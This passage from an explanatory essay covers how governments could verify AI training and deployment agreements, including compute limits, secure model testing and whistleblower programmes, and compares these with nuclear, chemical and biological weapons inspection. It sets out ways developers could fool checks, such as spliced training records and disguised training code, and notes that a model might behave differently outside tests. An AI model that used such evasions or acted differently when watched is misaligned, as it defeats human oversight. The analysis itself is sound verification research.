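4. On a computer that both sides trust, they load the snapshot from the start of an interval, repeat the declared training and compare the result with the next snapshot.

The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the job. If the record has 1,000 intervals and the company invented 50 of them, repeating 20 would expose at least one false interval about 64 per cent of the time. Repeating 60 would raise the chance to 96 per cent. Even if the company is honest, the results won't match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. In some experiments, though, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

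A company could still fool this check by joining the records of two different training jobs, so that only the interval at the join was false. Repeating 60 of the 1,000 intervals would then include the false one only 6 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest quick tests on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the numbers that make up the model. A company could also write "training" code that copied in a model it had prepared earlier, so inspectors would have to read the code too.

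One of the best defences is to make the company train on its data in a random order that it did not choose, because many tricks depend on a carefully arranged order. This doesn't work when a model generates its training data as it learns, which is common in the trial-and-error training that developers now rely on.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that requires no access to code. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer written questions. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. The groups could still serve customers but could not easily work together on a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them on camera.

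The slow connections might also prevent the operator from offering images or video, which need more data. If researchers found ways to train models with much less communication, the limits would no longer stop a forbidden training run.

A more recent proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would fingerprint all data entering and leaving a group of chips at the point where the data centre connects to the outside world. The two sides would not need to agree on a processor they both trusted, which is one of the hardest requirements of other methods. The fingerprints would be raw evidence of how the operator used its chips, and inspectors would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

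### Why a fixed limit on computing power goes out of date

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations without approval. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach the limit in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 289 days, giving inspectors many chances to notice it.

If better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year, developers would need a ninth as many after two years and an eighty-first as many after four.

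| Time since the agreement | Operations needed for the same capability | On 100,000 chips | On 10,000 chips | On 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 32 days | 322 days |
| After four years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 hours | 4 days | 36 days |

After two years, a developer with 10,000 chips could train in a month the kind of model the agreement was meant to control. This would comply with the rule because the run would use only about a ninth of the permitted operations. Faster chips would shorten these times further.

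Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. By the second year they would be looking for sites that satellites can barely detect, and by the fourth year for sites that look like hotels. They would also have more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Most of these may not hold AI chips, but inspectors might not know in advance which ones do.

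A lower limit also leaves less room for error. In a year, 100,000 chips could do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations. If inspectors could explain 95 per cent of that work, the rest would be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, too few for a forbidden run at the start of the agreement. A year later, the same capability would need only 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so a secret run would fit within the unexplained 5 per cent.

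Existing proposals set very different limits on AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which would ban training runs above a specified number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A developer with 1,000 chips could exceed the lowest limit in 29 days. The proposal with that limit would also require governments to monitor sets of as few as 16 H100s.

Whether the limit should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Governments that want to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands have to lower it continually. If they only want to examine the most advanced models before anyone else can build similar ones, they can raise it as the largest training runs grow. Belfield expects thresholds to work this way. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to give governments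 time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences.

Governments could gain more time by restricting the research that makes training cheaper. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. A small research team leaves much less evidence than a data centre, and searching its files would be a serious intrusion.

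### Testing a model without copying it

Suppose inspectors want to test whether Plover helps people grow dangerous viruses. Its developer won't hand over the model, because anyone with a copy could use it or sell it. The inspectors don't want to hand over their questions either, because the developer could train Plover to give safe answers to them.

One solution is a secure room inside another room. The inspectors bring their own computers and control the inner room, so the company cannot tamper with the test. People the company trusts control the outer room. They block radio signals and unauthorised cables, and check that nobody leaves with a storage device. The company sends Plover in, the inspectors run their questions, and only a short result comes out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

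*Confidential Computing* tries to do the same thing inside a chip. The company encrypts its model and the inspectors encrypt their questions. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the model on the questions, and the chip decrypts the material only for that program. The chip then digitally signs the result to prove which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software.

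The pilot shows that the procedure can work between parties who cooperate. A hostile government that physically holds the chips would be much harder to check. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. If AI chips had a flaw that software could not fix, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The secure room avoids some of this problem because inspectors can choose their own computers, but somebody has to build and guard the room.

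The inspectors also need to know that customers are using the same version of Plover that they tested. They could take a digital fingerprint of the model in the secure room and later compare it with a fingerprint of the model the company is running. They could also put a random sample of customers' questions to the tested model and see whether its answers match the ones customers received. Even an honest company might fail this comparison, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which causes small rounding differences that can change an answer. Making the model calculate in whole numbers would remove much of the variation.

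The same samples could show whether safeguards were still working. If a filter was supposed to block questions about viruses, inspectors could look for any that it let through. These checks would require storing customers' conversations, which might include medical or government secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days and letting large customers store their own.

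Inspectors who sample one service can't tell whether a copy of Plover is running elsewhere without a filter. To verify that safeguards apply to every copy, they would need to know where all the copies are. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the model inside one data centre and then monitoring that site closely. This would be impossible for an open model that anyone can download.

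### Protecting whistleblowers

A large secret project is hard to run without many employees knowing. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Builders, guards and suppliers may also notice a data centre that is missing from the registry.

An employee who reports a violation takes a serious risk, especially if the government is part of the scheme and can read private messages. Baker and colleagues propose that companies send all relevant employees, one at a time, to an office guarded by the inspectors. Every visit lasts equally long, so the company cannot tell who reported a violation. Each employee can read what the company declared about that employee's work, on a screen that neither the company nor the inspectors can see, and then say whether it is true. Employees therefore don't need to know about the whole plot to expose it. For example, someone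 who worked on a cyberattack model in March would notice if the company had declared it as a medical model.

Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to, and reported paying about $600 million in 2023. Paying only after someone else has confirmed an accusation would discourage false ones. Employees whom reporting would put in danger might need asylum more than money.

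These programmes need little new technology, so governments could start them sooner than most other methods. They would work less well against a small, loyal team whose members knew only their own part of the project. They may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people, although it would still need some to build and maintain the data centre.

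### Trade secrets and espionage

Companies worry that inspectors will learn how their models work, and governments worry that inspectors will be spies. A system that reports only "pass" or "fail" reveals very little, but it gives inspectors little information for explaining a strange result. They may need to see more and design new tests as they go. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it for them. Baker and colleagues add that an AI system might one day do the inspecting itself, since the two sides could erase its memory afterwards.

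Monitoring equipment could also hide a microphone or a means of sabotage. To guard against this, the two sides could agree on a simple public design, take random devices apart to check them, and keep the devices off the internet. Company staff would accompany inspectors. Publishing every detail of the equipment would help cheats defeat it, so Baker and colleagues think the inspectors might keep some methods secret.

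The registry could serve as a list of military targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments may be less willing to accept it for data centres that their banks and hospitals also depend on.

Staff from neutral countries might be less likely to steal secrets than staff from a rival power. But an international body would lack the satellites and spies of a large state, so it would depend on governments to share what they found. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. This would give a country like Chile some protection against secret violations by either power, but none if the two agreed to overlook a risk to Chileans.

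Secure testing might help Chile more directly. Chilean specialists could add their own questions, including some in Mapudungun, and receive Plover's score without seeing the model. They would not have to rely entirely on tests another country chose.

### False alarms

An honest company can look guilty if it uses its chips less efficiently than inspectors assume. In the earlier example, each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If inspectors assumed 5 × 10¹⁴, a fifth of the year's expected work would seem to be missing, enough for three forbidden training runs. If they assumed too low a rate, a company could hide a real run.

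Inspectors could reduce the problem by studying what comparable data centres achieve and helping the company to reach the same level. They could also respond in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation or closer monitoring, and only later a temporary shutdown or partial penalty. Each stage gives an honest company a chance to clear itself, but it also gives a dishonest one time to finish training a forbidden model. In the example, after two years that training would take only three days on 100,000 chips, so a month-long investigation could easily come too late.

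### Whether a followed procedure makes a model safe

Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that a filter stops 99 per cent of requests for help with viruses, that staff can switch the model off within ten minutes, and that the remaining risk is therefore acceptable. Inspectors could repeat the filter test and watch a shutdown drill. If both went as described, the inspectors would have verified that the developer followed its safety case.

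They would not have verified that the risk was acceptable, which depends on how many people will try to misuse Plover, what the remaining 1 per cent of requests could achieve, and whether ten minutes is fast enough. If the filter test contained only English questions, the 99 per cent figure could be accurate and still be of little use for judging how well the filter works in Chile. Baker and colleagues likewise note that even perfect proof that a company met a technical rule would not show whether the rule served its purpose.

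This problem is hardest to solve for the claim that Plover will stay under human control. Inspectors could confirm narrower relevant facts, for example that no copy has left a particular data centre or that the shutdown worked in a drill. But a model might behave differently outside the test, or gain new abilities when the company next updates it. Better cameras and more secure chips would make the test evidence more trustworthy, but they wouldn't rule out either possibility.

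The rules that inspectors can check most easily tend to be the least useful for judging safety. Inspectors can check a limit on training by counting operations, but such a limit permits a small dangerous model and may forbid a large harmless one. A rule that a model must be safe enough to release addresses the danger directly, but two competent inspectors could disagree about whether Plover meets it. An international certificate would therefore have to state which rule the inspectors checked, for which version of the model and on what date. Otherwise a Chilean bank might take proof that Plover's developer stayed below 10²⁶ operations as a promise that Plover was safe to use.

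## The record of nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long certified a narrow set of facts about nuclear material. Its safeguards inspectors report whether a state still has the material it declared and is using it peacefully, not whether a reactor is safe to live beside. According to Belfield, most assessments rate the agency as remarkably successful at monitoring and at building agreement on safeguards. Its inspectors have been good at checking states' declarations but much worse at finding what was left out of them, and they cannot force a government to let them in if it is determined to refuse.

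### How safeguards work

Most countries accept inspection under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that comply with safeguards (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

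The checks work like this:

1. The state declares how much nuclear material it has, in what form and where, and sends the agency the design of each plant.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's own books. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories.
3. They seal containers and install cameras, so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.
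4. If the agency cannot explain a discrepancy, its Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 governments.
5. The Board can find the state in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The agency measures possible losses in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. It aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA (2025)).

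In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its regular safeguards budget in the early 2020s was about €150 million a year, or about €115,000 for each location. That is only about twice the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The safeguards department had more than 800 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors.

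The nuclear inspection system took nearly two decades to build. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953. Its first inspections followed in the early 1960s, but it did not begin checking all the nuclear material in a country until the early 1970s.

### When 1 per cent is ten bombs

Accounting works well for items that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, but less well at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. Inspectors add the plutonium that arrived during the year to the amount there at the start, then subtract what left and what remains. If every measurement were perfect and no one had diverted any plutonium, the result would be zero.

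Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. No plant can measure that much plutonium perfectly, and an uncertainty of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is the standard deviation, a plant from which nothing has been diverted will appear to have lost or gained more than that about one year in three.

To limit false alarms at a plant to one year in twenty, inspectors have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it exceeded 260 kg, enough for over 30 bombs.

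Calculating the plutonium balance every month would raise the chance of noticing a sudden theft of 8 kg to about a third, because a 1 per cent measurement error on a month's plutonium is less than 7 kg. But with 12 tests a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, inspectors at a plant where nothing was missing would raise at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. These figures also leave out the plutonium stuck in pipes and tanks, which is hard to measure.

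At such plants, the agency therefore relies heavily on cameras, seals, sensors and inspectors present while the plant runs. Large data centres pose a similar problem because a small unexplained share of their computing can be enough for a forbidden training run.

### Iraq and the limits of a declaration

Before 1991, Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and passed its inspections. The uranium fuel it had declared was where it was supposed to be. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre that inspectors regularly visited. In practice, the inspectors went only to agreed points in the declared buildings.

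After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991 one team photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that even with these powers, the agency depended partly on intelligence services and informants to uncover the programme.

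The International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier reports were accurate about the material Iraq had declared, but they were nearly useless for telling its neighbours whether Iraq was building a bomb. An AI agency that visited only registered data centres could mislead governments in the same way.

### North Korea and the americium clock

In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when someone last purified the plutonium. Samples that inspectors took at the plant showed several dates, so North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it said and perhaps had much more of it.

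American satellite pictures showed two sites that looked like storage for the waste. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit them in a *special inspection*, which goes beyond the routine ones. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

A deal with the United States then froze the plutonium programme for about eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency still has no inspectors there, though its *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return "if and when requested" among its priorities.

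The inspectors exposed a false declaration within months of their first visit, using physical evidence that would have been very hard to forge. AI inspectors would have no evidence as reliable. A digital fingerprint can reveal later changes to a training record, but not whether the company invented the record.

### The Additional Protocol

The agency's members responded to both cases with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and any factories that make *centrifuges*, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can go to any building on a nuclear site, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material.

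The agency needs these powers to conclude that a state appears to have no undeclared material, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". As of its report for 2025, it had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with the protocol in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Nearly three decades after the reform, governments still lack this assurance for well over half of the states under safeguards.

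### Iran since 2015

Iran shows how quickly inspectors' knowledge can go out of date. In July 2015 it agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council endorsed the deal in a resolution reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent that weapons need. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol provisionally and let the agency monitor its centrifuge production. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

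| Period | What inspectors could check in Iran |
|---|---|
| 2016 to February 2021 | Declared material, centrifuge workshops, and other locations under the Additional Protocol |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared material, but no longer the workshops or the other locations |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Many undamaged facilities for part of the time, but none of the bombed ones |
| Since 28 February 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power plant |

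In June 2022 Iran also removed the remaining surveillance equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and says it can never recover that knowledge (IAEA (2025)).

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. The agency had concluded that three of these locations belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s (IAEA), so inspectors were establishing the facts roughly two decades late.

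Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in September 2025 to resume inspections lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it void. By then, inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, but the agency stopped its checks again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026. These dates come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). According to that report, Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, of which inspectors had recently visited only Bushehr.

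Just before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency believes that over 200 kg of the stock remains at one site, but it cannot say how much survived in total or where all of it is. The agency aims to detect a loss of such material within one month, but by the end of November 2026 it had been unable to check this stock for more than 17 months.

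The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any Council action (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). When the Board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some activities and later imposed sanctions (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). The same evidence can therefore lead to sanctions or to nothing, depending on relations among the great powers.

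At a Security Council meeting in October, the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the agency suggested that Iran restore access in small steps, and repeated that it could not confirm that all declared material was accounted for (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

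Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and the agency maintains that Iran cannot lawfully suspend its obligations. Still, other governments will have noticed that Iran's declared and inspected sites were among the targets, which makes the fear that a chip registry could become a list of targets look more serious.

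### Uranium and chips

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them object that software is much harder to track than uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would have no material to count, and so might lack the knowledge that makes the IAEA effective.

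Those who defend the comparison between nuclear and AI oversight would check compliance by counting chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for AI rules that need binding commitments and inspections. In a study that Hatz discusses, Baker argues that checking AI agreements could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early.

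The defenders have a good answer for large training runs. But the IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its yardstick for about half a century, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. An AI agency would have to keep revising its own yardstick as training methods improved, and each revision could reopen the argument among its members.

Hidden chips are also harder to find than hidden nuclear material. Uranium leaves traces that inspectors can collect with a cloth years later, which is how Iran's old activities came to light. Chips leave no such traces when they are moved out of a data centre. Large data centres are easier to spot, but Iraq's nuclear programme also used large buildings and a lot of electricity, and inspectors missed it before the Gulf War. Nuclear history offers no parallel to the publication of a model's weights.

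### States, companies and the reward for joining

The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants in countries such as Japan, because the state accepts the duty to allow inspections and passes it on to the operator. Critics point out that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but this difference matters less for inspectors' access than it may seem.

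Private ownership of AI developers could make inspection easier. In Iraq, North Korea and Iran, inspectors suspected the government itself. If an AI developer misled its own regulator, the host government might want the inspectors to find out. But nuclear inspection begins with a government's declaration, and a government that knows less than its developers could hardly provide an accurate one.

Countries would probably gain less from joining an AI agency than from joining the IAEA. Those that accepted nuclear safeguards gained access to reactors, fuel and training that few suppliers could provide, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA. A country can already buy access to a leading AI model over the internet or download an open one without accepting any inspection. Access to advanced chips would be a stronger incentive, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the governments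 of supplier countries, not the IAEA, control nuclear exports. An AI agency would likewise depend on the few governments that control the chip trade.

The shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima, which critics also say AI lacks, did not produce shared control. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study Hatz cites, write that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On that reading, better evidence of AI's dangers would not be enough to secure an agreement that one power expected to lock in its rival's lead.

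Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. One feature to avoid copying is the treaty's special treatment of the most powerful states. Chile has to open all its nuclear material to inspection, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states volunteer some civilian facilities. In 2024 the agency's conclusion about those five states covered material at only ten selected sites (JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency). An AI agency with the same rule could inspect any data centre in Chile, but only those that the governments chose to offer in the United States and China.

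## The record in chemical weapons, biological weapons and aviation

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives the most powerful states no special status. The United States, Russia and China must open their chemical plants to inspectors on the same terms as Chile. Many of those plants belong to private companies that, like AI developers, have trade secrets to protect. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors. In aviation, an international body audits governments, and the governments oversee the companies.

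### Inside a chemical plant

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body*. The OPCW's inspectors visit commercial factories because some ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can be turned into mustard gas in one step.

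Each state declares its relevant plants, and the OPCW chooses which ones to visit. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* tells British firms what to expect. A plant that uses thiodiglycol in large amounts gets at least 48 hours' notice. Two to four inspectors usually come, escorted by British officials. After a briefing from the company, they tour the plant and then go through its books to see whether the chemicals it bought and made match what it used, sold and threw away. They can stay for up to 96 hours. Before they leave, the company can ask them to correct errors or remove business secrets from the draft report, and the officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives.

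*Managed access* lets inspectors answer their question while the site hides unrelated secrets. The company may cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers or let only some inspectors into a sensitive area. It can also let inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. The British guide advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because a site that routinely hides things looks guilty. A company that doesn't give inspectors enough access can face prosecution under British law.

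A data centre could use many of the same measures to protect its secrets while inspectors counted its chips. They would work less well when inspectors checked how a company trained a model. A chemical plant can hide its secret recipe while inspectors look for a forbidden nerve agent, because the two are usually different things. But an AI developer's training code may be both its most valuable secret and the evidence the inspectors need.

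The OPCW's figures show that it concentrates on the most dangerous chemicals (OPCW, 2025). The last column assumes that inspectors keep up their 2024 pace.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals with little use except as weapons | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Dangerous chemicals with limited commercial use | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
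| Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other plants that could be adapted to make weapons | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Inspectors found serious errors or omissions in declarations on eleven of those 200 inspections. They never recorded an "uncertainty", which would have meant that they could not confirm a plant's compliance. The lack of uncertainties could mean that the chemical industry almost never makes weapons, or that a two-day search announced in advance would seldom catch a company that did. The inspectors took samples on only six visits.

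Of 807 international transfers large enough to declare, 567 showed discrepancies, according to the same OPCW report. Most of these are probably clerical errors, but an AI chip register that relied on two governments reporting the same sale would need many staff to distinguish mistakes from smuggling.

### What the OPCW destroyed

In July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons. Eight states had declared a total of 72,304 tonnes, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. No other treaty has eliminated an entire class of declared weapons on this scale. The destruction took 26 years, although the treaty allowed only ten, or 15 with an extension. Russia finished in 2017, six years before the United States.

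A country's declared stock may not be everything it holds. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia said it had destroyed its whole stock, somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. In November 2026 Britain also accused Russian forces of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). The OPCW is not a court, and when it sends its findings to the UN Security Council, Russia can veto any action.

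### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. To find hidden ones, the treaty allows a member state to demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, declared or not.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* entitles the accused state to at least 12 hours' notice and requires it to let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. While the inspectors wait, they can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. Under managed access, the state may keep a room closed, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the room holds nothing forbidden. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

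No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in nearly three decades. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting one. A government that makes a request may have to reveal how its spies learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared, and it may demand a search in return. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law article, argues that after an attack in the town of Douma in 2018, the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites.

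The OPCW's staff cannot make up for governments' reluctance to act. The organisation's Director-General told member states in October 2025 that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" under the treaty (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*).

An AI agency would need rules that let inspectors in sooner. A wait of up to five days is tolerable at a chemical plant because residues can stay in the pipes for a long time. An AI developer could delete a model's records within hours, or send a copy of the model abroad over the internet, without inspectors outside the site noticing. The agency would also be more effective if its own staff could start an inspection, although governments might be less willing to join an agency with that power.

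### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Within a year, an international operation had shipped them out of the country despite the civil war, and other countries destroyed most of them soon afterwards. Those chemicals could no longer kill anyone, which was a real achievement whatever else Syria was hiding.

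A special OPCW team then spent a decade asking about gaps in the declaration. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and six chemical warfare agents. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The government also kept using chemical weapons. In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons (Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The investigators worked largely from witnesses, samples and weapon fragments, because Syria did not let them in. The following year, OPCW members imposed a mild penalty on Syria by suspending its voting rights.

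President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria had originally declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria in recent weeks*, 2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first time they had verified any destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). Syria's emergency minister says his government has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

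### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection agency. Its support office in Geneva has only about four staff. Members are supposed to submit yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, and about half do. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, three members voted against, and ten abstained.

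The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, along with the United States and Britain. Around the time it joined, it began expanding its secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

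The outside world learned much of the truth from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several of the sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts denied any violation. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. A violation this large had lasted well over a decade before an insider revealed it, which supports the case for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

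Governments began negotiating inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, allowed visits to some of them, and provided for investigations when a state suspected a violation. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence research and companies' secrets at risk. With the most important member opposed, the talks collapsed.

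Drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. Their most valuable secret can be a strain of microbe, which an inspector might carry away on a swab. They also feared that an unfounded accusation of making weapons would ruin their reputation. The American chemical industry had supported inspections a few years earlier, partly for commercial reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with countries outside it, and the industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if their country stayed out of the biological protocol.

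The objection that inspections wouldn't work has some merit. A few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so inspectors cannot account for germs by weight as they can for uranium. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before a visit. AI raises similar problems, since anyone who has a copy of a model can make more, and an honest developer and a criminal may run it on the same chips. But inspectors could still have asked why a supposed vaccine plant had an explosives chamber. Even if inspections catch only careless cheats, they make cheating harder for everyone else.

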